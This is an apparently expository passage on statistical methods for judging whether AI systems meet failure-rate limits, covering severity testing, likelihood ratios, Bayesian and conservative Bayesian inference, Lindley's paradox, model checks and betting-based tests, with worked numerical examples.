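| Failures | p-value if the null is "at most 1 in 1,000" | p-value if the null is "at least 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 64.7% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 99.6% |

After 3 failures, the tester can't reject either null hypothesis at the 5% threshold, so the system passes if the regulator presumes compliance and fails if the regulator presumes a breach. The same is true of every count from 1 to 6, and a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 produces a count in that range in 92% of tests.

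A developer who has to refute "at least 1 in 1,000" needs a test with no failures, and has an 80% chance of getting one only if the true failure rate is 1 in 13,000 or lower. A critic who has to refute "at most 1 in 1,000" has an 80% chance of succeeding only if the true rate is 3 in 1,000 or higher. These rates differ by a factor of 40, and for systems with rates between them, the verdict depends heavily on which claim is presumed true until refuted.

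The presumption also affects how much testing people want to do. With 100 runs, a tester who presumes compliance can reject the claim only if there are 2 or more failures. A system that fails 1 time in 100, ten times the limit, would pass 74% of such tests, so the developer has a reason to keep tests small. If the regulator presumes a breach, a test of 100 runs is useless to the developer, because even a system at the limit would complete it without a failure 90% of the time.

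### Many behaviours at once

Evaluators usually test more than one behaviour. Suppose they test 20 behaviours in 3,000 runs each, the system shows each behaviour at exactly the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, and the results are independent. If they reject a claim at 7 or more failures, each test has a false rejection rate of 3.3%, but the chance of at least one false rejection is 49%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false rejection rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false rejection below 5%, the evaluators use a threshold of 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25% for each behaviour, which means rejecting at 10 or more failures. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the correction works even if the behaviours tend to occur together. The stricter threshold reduces power, so the chance of detecting a behaviour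 with a true rate of 3 in 1,000 falls from 79% to 41%.

A correction protects whoever benefits from the null hypothesis. If the evaluators presume compliance, the Bonferroni correction makes false accusations against the developer less likely but lets more bad behaviours go undetected. If they presume a breach, the correction makes each behaviour harder for the developer to clear. But if the developer may release the system only after clearing all 20 behaviours, no correction is necessary. A system that should not be released has at least one behaviour at or above the limit, and the uncorrected test wrongly clears that behaviour at most 5% of the time.

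Whether to adjust error rates therefore depends on which error matters. Mayo and Cox (2006) examine when testers must take such selection effects into account. Mayo and Spanos give the guiding idea that testers should adjust the error rates if the selection changes how well the test can detect the error of interest. An evaluator who tests 20 behaviours and reports only the worst should adjust them, because the worst of 20 often looks bad by chance.

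### Error rates and the case at hand

A person deciding about one system may not care how often a rule goes wrong over many systems. Neyman and Pearson's own account invites this complaint. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had doubted that any calculation of probabilities could show whether a particular cluster of stars forms a real group. Neyman and Pearson agreed with him that no test based on probability can by itself provide valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They offered instead "rules to govern our behaviour", which keep us from being wrong too often in the long run. Like someone who accepts only the weak form of Cournot's principle, their tester knows that her rule rarely goes wrong, but not whether it has gone wrong this time.

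Researchers nevertheless use these tests as if they measured evidence. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson note in *Evidence in Classical Statistics* that scientists often express the strength of evidence in p-values and power, and they consider the dominance of such methods a puzzle for epistemologists.

Pearson did not accept the purely behavioural view. *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?* (Mayo, 1992) argues that the theory grew out of an attempt to learn about the causes of experimental results, for example to tell genuine effects from spurious ones. In 1955 Pearson told Fisher that he and Neyman had always shared Fisher's view of a test as "a means of learning".

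The statistician George Barnard had an example of what goes wrong if one thinks only of long-run performance. In 1919 two expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to test Einstein's theory of gravity, and bad weather left them with fewer usable pictures than they had hoped for. According to Mayo's 2018 account, Barnard thought scientists would laugh at anyone who reported a smaller margin of error because a repetition of the expedition would probably yield more pictures. Similarly, if an outage ends a planned test of 3,000 runs after 300, the relevant error rates are those of a test with 300 runs. (It is a different matter if the tester stops because of the results she has seen.)

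Mayo and Spanos compare a test to a difficult exam on which a student gets a very high score, one that would be extraordinary for someone who had not mastered most of the material. A behaviourist would justify concluding that she has mastered it on the grounds that people who reason this way are rarely wrong. Mayo and Spanos justify the conclusion by what the score indicates about this student. The error rate matters because it describes how well the exam can expose ignorance.

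### Severity

Mayo and Spanos turn this idea into a measure. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a result that agrees less well if the claim were false. Severity is that probability. It depends on the test, the result and the claim, so one result can support many claims to different degrees.

Suppose the system fails k times in n runs. A result less favourable to the claim "the rate is below r" would be more than k failures. If the claim is false, the rate is r or higher, and more than k failures are least probable when it is exactly r. Taking this worst case, and writing K for the number of failures the test could have produced,

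SEV(rate below r) = P(K > k; rate = r).

For claims in the other direction, SEV(rate above r) = P(K < k; rate = r). After 0 failures, the first formula becomes 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For the claim "below 1 in 1,000", this gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.95. The table shows the severity of several claims after 3,000 runs.

| Claim about the failure rate | Severity after 0 failures | Severity after 3 failures |
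|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 2,000 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Below 2 in 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| Below 3 in 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.98 |

If an outage had ended the test after 300 runs with no failures, the severity of "below 1 in 1,000" would be only 0.26.

A test with 3 failures in 3,000 runs finds no evidence of a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, but a developer can't conclude from this that the system meets that limit. A system exactly at the limit would have produced more than 3 failures in only 35% of tests, so the result would be unsurprising even if the rate were slightly above the limit. The test does support the claim that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, because a system that failed that often would have produced more than 3 failures in 98% of tests. A severity assessment therefore reports how large an excess over the limit the test has ruled out, rather than only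 that the limit was "not rejected".

Mayo and Spanos call the developer's mistake the fallacy of acceptance. In their example, "Ms Rosy" tests the hypothesis that an average is at most 12, with a standard error of 0.2, and will reject it if she observes an average above 12.4. She observes 12.3, does not reject the hypothesis, and concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. If the true average were 12.1, she would observe a figure above 12.3 only 16% of the time, so her conclusion has a severity of 0.16. With the same observation, the claim that the true average is at most 13 has a severity of 0.9997.

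Mayo and Spanos found papers from the 1950s in which Neyman himself calls it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test failed to reject it. He advised checking the test's power first, and thought the conclusion reasonable if the power was, say, 95% or more against the departures that matter. But power is calculated from the cut-off, not the observed result, so it is the same for every result that falls short of the cut-off. If a tester rejects at 7 or more failures, the test's power against a rate of 2 in 1,000 is 39%, whether she then sees 0 failures or 6. The claim that the rate is below 2 in 1,000 passes with severity 0.998 after 0 failures and 0.39 after 6. Power therefore equals the severity for the least favourable result that still passes, and understates it for the others.

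Severity does not measure how probable a claim is. After 3 failures in 3,000 runs, the claim "below 1 in 1,000" has a severity of 0.35 and "above 1 in 1,000" has a severity of 0.42, so the test supports neither. A claim can also pass with high severity and still be improbable. A batch of 1,000 systems might contain 10 that never fail and 990 that fail at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. If a tester runs each system 3,000 times, the 10 good systems and about 49 of the others will show no failures. The claim "below 1 in 1,000" passes with a severity of 0.95 for all 59, but it is true of only 17% of them.

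Critics of severity have pointed to such conflicts between severity and probability. Mayo and Spanos reply that severity has a different purpose, which is to measure how well a test has probed a claim, and that error-based tests were designed to avoid depending on prior probabilities, which testers often cannot justify. This reply is reasonable when nobody knows what share of systems comply, but a buyer who knows that only 1% of the batch complies should not ignore that figure.

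### What a large test can reject

Severity applies to rejections too. After 8 failures in 3,000 runs, the claim that the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000 has a severity of 0.99. The severity falls to 0.74 for "above 2 in 1,000" and 0.32 for "above 3 in 1,000". The tester has good evidence that the system exceeds the limit but poor evidence that it fails more than three times as often as permitted.

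The distinction matters most in large tests, as the psychologist Paul Meehl showed. His *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) argued that two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything, so the null hypothesis of no difference is practically always false. He and David Lykken examined 45 variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, for more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota. They found statistically significant relationships in 91% of the pairs of variables.

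This leads to a paradox in which more precise experiments make it harder for a theory to pass a test in physics but easier in psychology. Suppose a worthless psychological theory predicts that one group will score higher than another. Some difference almost certainly exists, and half the time it goes in the predicted direction, so the theory's chance of passing approaches one half as the test becomes more powerful. In physics, a theory usually predicts a particular value, and better measurements can detect smaller errors in that prediction.

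Tests of AI systems can be of either type. If the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, more runs make the test harder to survive, as in physics. But suppose a developer predicts that new standing instructions will lower a model's failure rate, and the null hypothesis is that they will not. In a huge test, she has about an even chance of success even if the idea behind the new wording is worthless, because almost any change of wording probably shifts the rate slightly up or down. Predicting that the rate will fall by half would be riskier. Meehl also warned against transferring support from a statistical hypothesis to the theory that suggested it. A lower failure rate would not show that the developer's explanation of the improvement is right.

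Even a physics-like test can reject a claim when the true rate is only slightly above the claimed limit. With about 62 million runs, a tester would have an 80% chance of rejecting the claim "at most 1 in 1,000" if the true rate were 1.01 in 1,000. The rejection would be correct, but few people would care about so small an excess. The p-value doesn't show how large the excess is. Seven failures in 3,000 runs and 3,101 failures in 3 million both have a p-value of about 3%. Yet the claim that the rate exceeds 1.1 in 1,000 has a severity of 0.95 in the small test and less than 0.001 in the large one. Mayo and Spanos conclude that a result at a given significance level indicates a smaller departure from the null hypothesis when the test is larger, although researchers often assume the opposite.

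### A severe test of what an algorithm predicts

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) applies these ideas to algorithms that make predictions about people. Developers often cannot observe what they want to predict, such as whether an applicant would thrive at law school, so they use a substitute such as grades. The algorithm may then predict something else, such as race. Coston tests the claim that an algorithm predicts the permissible outcomes better than an impermissible one, a property that psychologists call discriminant validity.

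She places the burden of proof on the algorithm. For each outcome, a loss measures how far the algorithm's predictions are from what happened. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss for the impermissible outcome is no higher than that for at least one permissible outcome. If the tester rejects it, the algorithm passes. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the test limits the probability of passing a bad algorithm but not that of failing a good one.

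The tester first uses part of the data to convert the algorithm's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. On fresh data, she computes every person's loss for every outcome. If there is one permissible outcome, she uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the loss for the impermissible outcome tends to be higher. If there are several, she ranks the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted and averages the rank of the impermissible one. She then repeatedly shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes to see how often chance alone produces an average rank that high.

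Coston tried the procedure on data about American law students. A standard algorithm used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. Two other versions used a training method meant to hide race or gender. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. In a second study, she used data from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years.

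To allow for several tests, she used Holm's method, which rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni's. With m tests, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ m, the next with 5% ÷ (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

| Algorithm | Impermissible outcome | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, standard | Gender | about 0 | 0.0125 | passed |
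| Law school, gender hidden | Gender | about 0 | 0.0167 | passed |
| Law school, standard | Race | about 1 | 0.025 | inconclusive |
| Law school, race hidden | Race | about 1 | not reached | inconclusive |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.0255 | 0.025 | inconclusive |
| COMPAS | Age under 25 | about 1 | not reached | inconclusive |

Of the four outcomes, the standard law school algorithm predicted gender worst for 45.7% of students and best for 2.4%. It predicted race best for 91%. Coston considers this a serious concern about an algorithm meant to predict academic success.

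The 91% may be largely due to the data, in which 93% of students are white. An algorithm that couldn't distinguish white students from others could give everyone a 93% probability of being white and have a small loss for nearly all of them. For an outcome that splits the students evenly, such as above-median grades, an equally uninformative algorithm would have a large loss for everyone. Coston's results for family income suggest that uneven outcomes do have this effect. About 8% of applicants were in the top income category, and the algorithm gave them a higher score than other applicants only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet it had a lower loss for income than for grades in 92% of cases, and the test was again inconclusive, with a p-value of about 1.

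More data would not help in such a case, although Coston recommends it as the first response to an inconclusive result. The null hypothesis about losses is true even though the algorithm hardly tracks income, so the statistical hypothesis does not match the claim it was meant to represent. For race, there is independent evidence against the standard algorithm, which gives a white student a higher score than a non-white one 89% of the time but ranks a student with above-median first-year grades above one with lower grades only 63% of the time. The evidence against the version trained to hide race is much weaker, since its scores correlate less with race (0.10) than with first-year grades (0.16).

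COMPAS missed the threshold for race by 0.0005. It would have passed at the 5% level if Coston had tested race alone, so the result for race depended on her decision to test age as well. Such a narrow miss provides little evidence about the tool, and Coston treats the result as tenuous. Passing would have shown only that the scores predict re-arrest better than they predict race. Coston also points out that re-arrest is a doubtful measure of crime, because the police are more likely to arrest people from some groups even where the underlying crime rates are the same.

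## Weighing evidence for and against: likelihood and Bayesian confirmation

Coston's verdict on COMPAS depended on a difference of 0.0005 in a p-value. Many statisticians and philosophers prefer to measure how strongly a test result supports one hypothesis over another. They think the tester should report that strength, and they treat the choice of what to do about it as a separate decision.

### The law of likelihood

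Egon Pearson wrote in 1938 that the only valid reason to reject a statistical hypothesis is that some alternative makes the observed events more probable. In 1965, the philosopher Ian Hacking turned this idea into a principle, the law of likelihood. As Mayo states it in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019), data are better evidence for hypothesis H₁ than for H₀ if they are more probable under H₁. The likelihood ratio, P(data; H₁) ÷ P(data; H₀), measures how much better. Neyman and Pearson used the same ratio to sort all possible results before a test, whereas followers of Hacking's law compute it only for the result they got.

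Suppose a tester compares failure rates of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500, which are half and twice the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate by 4, and each success multiplies it by 0.998 ÷ 0.9995, or about 0.9985.

| Failures in 3,000 runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 to 1 for 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 | 1.4 to 1 for 1 in 2,000 |
| 8 | 730 to 1 for 1 in 500 |

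Fisher's test did not reject the claim of "at most 1 in 1,000" after either 0 or 3 failures, but the likelihood ratios for these two results are very different. Three failures hardly favour either rate, because we would expect 1.5 failures at the lower rate and 6 at the higher. Saint-Mont's *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) gives a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, by which a ratio below about 3 deserves no more than "a bare comment" and one above 100 is decisive. Richard Royall, who built an approach to statistics on the law of likelihood, suggested 8 and 16 as benchmarks. Hacking himself came to doubt that a given ratio, such as 8, means the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) agrees that this is a problem but argues that a suitable calibration can solve it.

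Royall's approach belongs to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls likelihoodism, which restricts statisticians to comparing hypotheses by objective likelihoods. Royall held that observations have "no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis". Mayo, who quotes him in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), asks what use it is to learn that one hypothesis is less likely than another if this gives no evidence for or against either. Suppose a system fails 30 times in 3,000 runs. The likelihood ratio favours a failure rate of 1 in 500 over 1 in 2,000 by more than 10¹⁶ to 1, but a system with the higher rate would produce 30 or more failures in only about two in a trillion such tests. Both hypotheses fit the data very badly, and the likelihood ratio does not show this.

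The law also favours hypotheses that someone invents after seeing the data. If runs 412, 1,730 and 2,655 failed, someone could propose that the system was bound to fail on exactly those runs. That hypothesis gives the record a probability of 1, whereas a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives it a probability of about 1 in 20 billion. By the law of likelihood, the record is overwhelming evidence for the invented hypothesis over the 1 in 1,000 rate. The law also does not directly apply to the developer's claim, since "at most 1 in 1,000" covers many rates, each with its own likelihood.

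### From likelihood to probability

Bayesians deal with these difficulties by giving hypotheses probabilities before the test. Bayes's theorem then gives their probabilities afterwards. For two hypotheses, its simplest form is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of the other. Suppose a tester initially considers a failure rate of 1 in 500 ten times as probable as a rate of 1 in 2,000. After a test with 0 failures, she considers the lower rate nine times as probable as the higher one. A colleague who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the higher rate still favours it, by 11 to 1. The result confirms the lower rate for both, in the Bayesian sense of raising its probability, and shifts their odds by the same factor of 90.

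Prior odds also explain why nobody should believe that the system was bound to fail on runs 412, 1,730 and 2,655. There are 4.5 billion ways to place three failures among 3,000 runs, and before the test there was no reason to single out this combination.

To evaluate the claim "at most 1 in 1,000", a Bayesian spreads her prior probability over all possible failure rates. She multiplies the prior weight of each rate by its likelihood, rescales the results to sum to 1, and adds up the weight on rates up to 1 in 1,000. The calculation is easy if the prior is a Beta distribution, because k failures in n runs turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 alike. Beta(1, 999) suits someone who expects a rate of around 1 in 1,000.

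| | Probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, flat prior | Same, Beta(1, 999) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| After 0 failures | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| After 3 failures | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| After 8 failures | 0.004 | 0.02 |

With a flat prior, the posterior probabilities after 0 and 3 failures equal the severity of the same claim to two decimal places. After 0 failures, for example, the severity is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ and the posterior probability is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰¹. But a severity of 0.95 means that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in 95% of such tests, whereas a posterior probability of 0.95 means that, given the prior and the result, there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction between classical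 and Bayesian "confidence", but notes that people base decisions on either kind.

Severity and posterior probability differ when the prior is not flat. In the batch of 1,000 systems of which only 10 complied, a test without failures left the claim with a severity of 0.95 but a probability of only 17%. Conversely, if 99% of a batch complies, a system that has completed a single run without failing is more than 99% likely to comply, but the claim has passed with a severity of only 0.001. Mayo, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, calls such claims probable but "terribly tested by these data", and warns against being satisfied when numbers that measure different things agree.

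### Decisions instead of falsification

A Bayesian does not need the term "falsified". With the Beta(1, 999) prior, 8 failures lower the probability of the claim from 0.63 to 0.02, but the claim does not count as refuted at any point in that decline. If 9,000 further runs produce only 4 failures, its probability rises to 0.54.

A Bayesian decides how to act by comparing expected losses. Suppose a regulator considers it 30 times as bad to approve a system that exceeds the limit as to block one that meets it. If q is the probability that the system exceeds the limit, the expected loss is 30q for approving it and 1 − q for blocking it, so the regulator should approve it if q is below 1/31, or about 3.2%. This threshold replaces the agreed rule of practical falsification, but it is derived from the stakes. Evidence that is strong enough to approve a system for drafting emails may therefore be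 too weak to approve it for handling medical records.

Bayesians also argue that classical tests measure evidence incorrectly. A p-value includes the probability of results more extreme than the observed one, and Jeffreys complained in 1939 that a true hypothesis can therefore be rejected because it "failed to predict observable results that have not occurred". Saint-Mont gives an example in which two hypotheses both assign the observed value a probability of 2%, but one assigns more extreme values a probability of 1% and the other 40%. The p-values are therefore 3% and 42%, and a tester would reject only the first hypothesis, even though the extreme values it made improbable did not occur.

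The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, whose book *Scientific Reasoning* (1989) defends Bayesian confirmation, raised the related objection that a classical verdict can depend on when the experimenter intended to stop. Suppose a developer wants to refute the hypothesis that a system fails at least 1 time in 1,000. The system completes 3,799 runs without failure and fails on the next. If the developer had planned 3,800 runs, the p-value is the probability of at most one failure in those runs, which is 10.7% at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If she had planned to continue until the first failure, the p-value is the probability of no failure in the first 3,799 runs, which is 2.2% at the same rate. At a threshold of 5%, she has refuted the hypothesis only under the second plan. The likelihood ratio between any two failure rates is the same under both plans, so a Bayesian draws the same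 conclusion from both.

A defender of error control can reply that the plan affects how often the procedure misleads people, which is a fact about the test and not merely about the developer's thoughts. That is true, and it matters to anyone choosing a testing procedure, but it is less clear why it should matter to someone who already has the 3,800 results and wants to know how often this system fails.

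### Lindley's paradox

The conflict is greatest in large tests. Suppose an operator moves a model with a well-established failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 to new servers and wants to know whether the rate has changed. Her null hypothesis is that the rate is still 1 in 1,000. If it has changed, she considers every rate between 0 and 1 in 100 equally probable.

| Runs | Failures | Failures per 1,000 runs | p-value (two-sided) | Likelihood ratio for "no change" |
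|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 335 | 1.117 | just under 5% | 9 to 1 |
| 30 million | 30,341 | 1.011 | just under 5% | 100 to 1 |

At a 5% threshold, a classical tester rejects "no change" in both cases. If the operator started with even odds, she gives "no change" a probability of 90% after the smaller test and 99% after the larger one. For a fixed p-value, however small, and almost any prior, the ratio in favour of the null hypothesis grows without limit as the sample grows. Dennis Lindley presented this paradox in 1957, and *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) reports that he acknowledged Jeffreys had already described the facts in 1939.

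This is because the alternative is so vague. In both tests, the single rate that fits the data best beats "no change" by about 7 to 1. But the operator's alternative is spread over a range of 10 failures per 1,000 runs, while the larger test determines the rate to within about 0.006 per 1,000. Almost all of the alternative's probability is therefore on rates that predict the result poorly, and averaging over them lowers the alternative's likelihood. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) attributes the dependence on sample size to this "Ockham factor", which penalises hypotheses compatible with almost any result.

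*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) points out that the p-value cannot stay fixed as the sample grows if the null hypothesis is false. If the true rate on the new servers were 1.117 in 1,000, 30 million runs would produce about 33,500 failures, some 20 standard deviations above the number expected if the rate had not changed. Both schools would then reject "no change". A result of 30,341 failures is consistent with either a very slight change in the rate or none, and the schools disagree about which to believe.

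That depends on whether "exactly no change" should get a lump of prior probability. It might for a change of servers, but for a developer's claim of "at most 1 in 1,000" there is usually no reason to single out the limit, and without a lump the paradox disappears. With a flat prior over all rates, 30,341 failures in 30 million runs give a probability of about 2.5% that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, in line with the one-sided p-value. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) keeps the lump but constructs priors for the alternative that are indifferent to the sample size, which also removes the paradox.

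If the operator had allowed for rates up to 1 in 10, the ratio in favour of "no change" would have been 1,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, although her estimate of the new rate, if it had changed, would have been the same. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, think this is "really a problem without a solution". They conclude that Bayesian methods are good for inference within a model but generally poor at giving the probability that a model is true.

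### When the prior decides the verdict

The regulator who approves systems at q below 3.2% faces a more ordinary version of this difficulty. After 0 failures in 3,000 runs, the probability q that the system exceeds the limit is 5.0% with the flat prior and 1.8% with Beta(1, 999). She should therefore block the system if she uses the flat prior but approve it if she uses Beta(1, 999), so a developer could choose a prior to get the verdict he wants.

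The choice of prior matters less with enough data. After 10,000 runs without a failure, both priors make the claim more than 99.99% probable. For some purposes the prior hardly matters. For example, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) shows that ranking models by their estimated success rates under a uniform prior gives the same order as ranking by average accuracy. Priors matter most for rare failures and for questions about individual prompts, each of which the tester can run only a few times.

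Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) study the second kind of question in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They gave each prompt's pass rate its own Beta prior, ran each prompt repeatedly, and combined the posteriors into whatever summary they wanted. One system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano with web search, correctly answered 17 of 27 questions (63%) from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, in a single run. The repeated runs put its average pass rate at about 54%, and the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was only 6.

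The gap between 17 and 6 is partly due to the definitions, since a question with a pass rate of 0.6 will usually count as a success in a single run but is well below 0.9. The prior also contributes, because with a flat prior even a question that the system answers correctly 15 times out of 15 has only an 81% probability of a pass rate above 0.9. The approach is more informative about the worst prompt. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues found a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refuses at least one of them less than 2% of the time. A single run can show that the model failed to refuse a request, but not whether it nearly always fails to refuse it.

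Kher and colleagues also used the posteriors to decide which prompt to run next, picking the one that should most reduce the uncertainty. On the two benchmarks for agents, this method needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than treating all prompts equally. On JailbreakBench, where the model refused nearly every prompt more than 95% of the time, it saved almost no runs at a threshold of 0.95.

### Assuming the worst prior

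Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a more cautious answer to the complaint about priors. In the early 1990s, British experts could not agree that the software protecting the Sizewell B nuclear reactor would fail in at most 1 demand in 10,000, and the regulators eventually accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recalls that nobody could say clearly how confident the assessors were in either figure. It adds that experts find it hard to state even one or two points of a prior, let alone the whole distribution.

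Their method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, uses only the beliefs the expert can defend and takes the worst case consistent with them. Suppose she is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, there is a 99% chance that the rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 1% chance that the system fails on every run. The chance of a failure on the next run is then about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues admit that the approach is "very unforgiving" until the expert can add extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

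Zhao and colleagues extended it to tests with failures, because self-driving cars do crash occasionally. Suppose a developer can defend a confidence of 80% that her system's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. To make the claim "at most 1 in 1,000" look as bad as possible after a test without failures, a critic places the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000. The chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure is 0.741 at the lower rate and 0.050 at the higher one, so the probability of the claim is at least

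(0.8 × 0.741) ÷ (0.8 × 0.741 + 0.2 × 0.050) = 0.98.

It would be 0.94 if she could defend a confidence of only 50%, and 0.62 at 10%.

The flat prior seems modest, but it strongly assumes that a system failing more than 1 time in 1,000 would fail far more often than that. The same calculation shows how much this assumption matters. The flat prior gives rates of at most 1 in 10,000 a probability of just 0.0001, and someone who could defend only that figure would end up with a worst-case probability of 0.0015 for the claim, not 0.95. The flat prior starts with 99.9% of its weight above 1 in 1,000, but nearly all of that is on rates such as 10% or 50%, which a few dozen runs without a failure practically eliminate.

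The worst prior depends on the result. After 3 failures, the critic can lower the claim's probability most by supposing that if the system is as good as the developer hopes, it is extremely good, because such a system would almost never fail three times. If the developer says that the rate cannot be below 1 in 100,000, the critic puts the 80% at that rate, and the worst-case probability of the claim falls below 0.0001. This seems too low for a result that fits a rate of 1 in 1,000 so well, and it suggests that the developer needs to say more about her prior before a test that may produce failures.

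The worst prior also depends on the claim, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Suppose the system has completed 3,000 runs without a failure and the developer wants the probability that it will complete another 3,000. By their formula, the critic should move the doubtful 20% down to a failure rate of about 1 in 2,900, since a system that bad could easily pass the first test and fail the next. The probability of another 3,000 runs without a failure is then 70%. Reusing the prior that was worst for the claim "at most 1 in 1,000" would give 73%, which is slightly optimistic.

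*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It uses a set of priors for the failure rate in each domain of use and reports the range of conclusions they lead to. With such methods, testers don't have to make assumptions they can't justify about the shape of the prior, but someone still has to defend the 80% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems turned out to be sound after passing similar checks. Nuclear engineers may have such records, but developers of language models replace their products every few months and will find it harder to say which earlier systems are similar enough.

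### Testing the Bayesian model itself

Gelman and Shalizi answer the complaint about priors differently. They treat the prior as one of the assumptions of a statistical model, like independence, and want testers to check all of these assumptions against data. They reject the view, which they attribute to Howson and Urbach among others, that learning consists only of updating probabilities. Updating by Bayes' theorem can only shift probability among hypotheses the tester has already included. If she assumes a constant failure rate and independent runs, updating cannot reveal that failures come in bursts.

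Their remedy is the posterior predictive check. The tester fits the model, uses it to simulate many new data sets of the same size, and looks for ways the real data differ from them. Suppose three failures in 3,000 runs all fall within ten consecutive runs. With a flat prior, only about 1 in 2,000 simulated data sets contains three failures so close together. The tester should therefore distrust the model, and the posterior probability of 0.35 she calculated from it, even if she doesn't know what caused the burst.

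Gelman and Shalizi describe how such a check changed their own field. A model of American voting allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income affected voting in the same way everywhere. Graphs comparing the data with the fitted model showed that this assumption was wrong. A better model showed that the votes of rich and poor people differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers found this without calculating the probability that either model was true.

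A tester can check the prior in a similar way, by calculating how probable it made the results before the test. The flat prior gives every number of failures from 0 to 3,000 the same probability, so the chance of 8 or fewer is 9 in 3,001, or 0.3%. By the standards of a significance test, all three results in the running example count heavily against the flat prior. Beta(1, 999) gives 8 or fewer failures a probability of about 92%. The regulator who hesitated between the two priors therefore has a reason to prefer Beta(1, 999), although the check cannot show that it is the best prior available.

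Posterior predictive checks bring back much of what Bayesians had hoped to avoid. They use the probability of unobserved results, which Jeffreys objected to, and they reject a model without naming an alternative, as Gillies wanted. Gelman and Shalizi welcome this and describe model checks as severe tests in Mayo's sense. Statisticians disagree about whether the checks have enough power, since the model has already been fitted to the data used to check it. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that this falsificationist version of Bayesian philosophy is underdeveloped.

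## Testing by betting against the claim

Someone who doubts a probabilistic claim can also bet against it. If a system fails at most 1 time in 1,000, then a bet that returns 1,000 times the stake when a run fails, and nothing otherwise, does not make money on average. If a sceptic makes many such bets and greatly multiplies her starting capital without ever risking more than that capital, she has evidence against the claim. The French mathematician Jean Ville developed the mathematics of such bets in 1939, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk later built a general theory of statistical testing on it.

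### The betting protocol

Vovk describes the test as a game between Forecaster, who states probabilities, and Sceptic, who bets against them with a starting capital of 1. Each round has three steps.

1. Forecaster announces a probability for each possible outcome of the next run.
2. Sceptic assigns each outcome a factor by which she will multiply her capital if it occurs. No factor may be negative, and their average, weighted by Forecaster's probabilities, must be 1.
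3. The run takes place, and Sceptic multiplies her capital by the factor for the observed outcome.

The average of 1 makes the bet fair if Forecaster's probabilities are correct. Because the factors cannot be negative, Sceptic can lose everything but cannot go into debt. If she could borrow without limit, she could recover any loss by making a larger bet.

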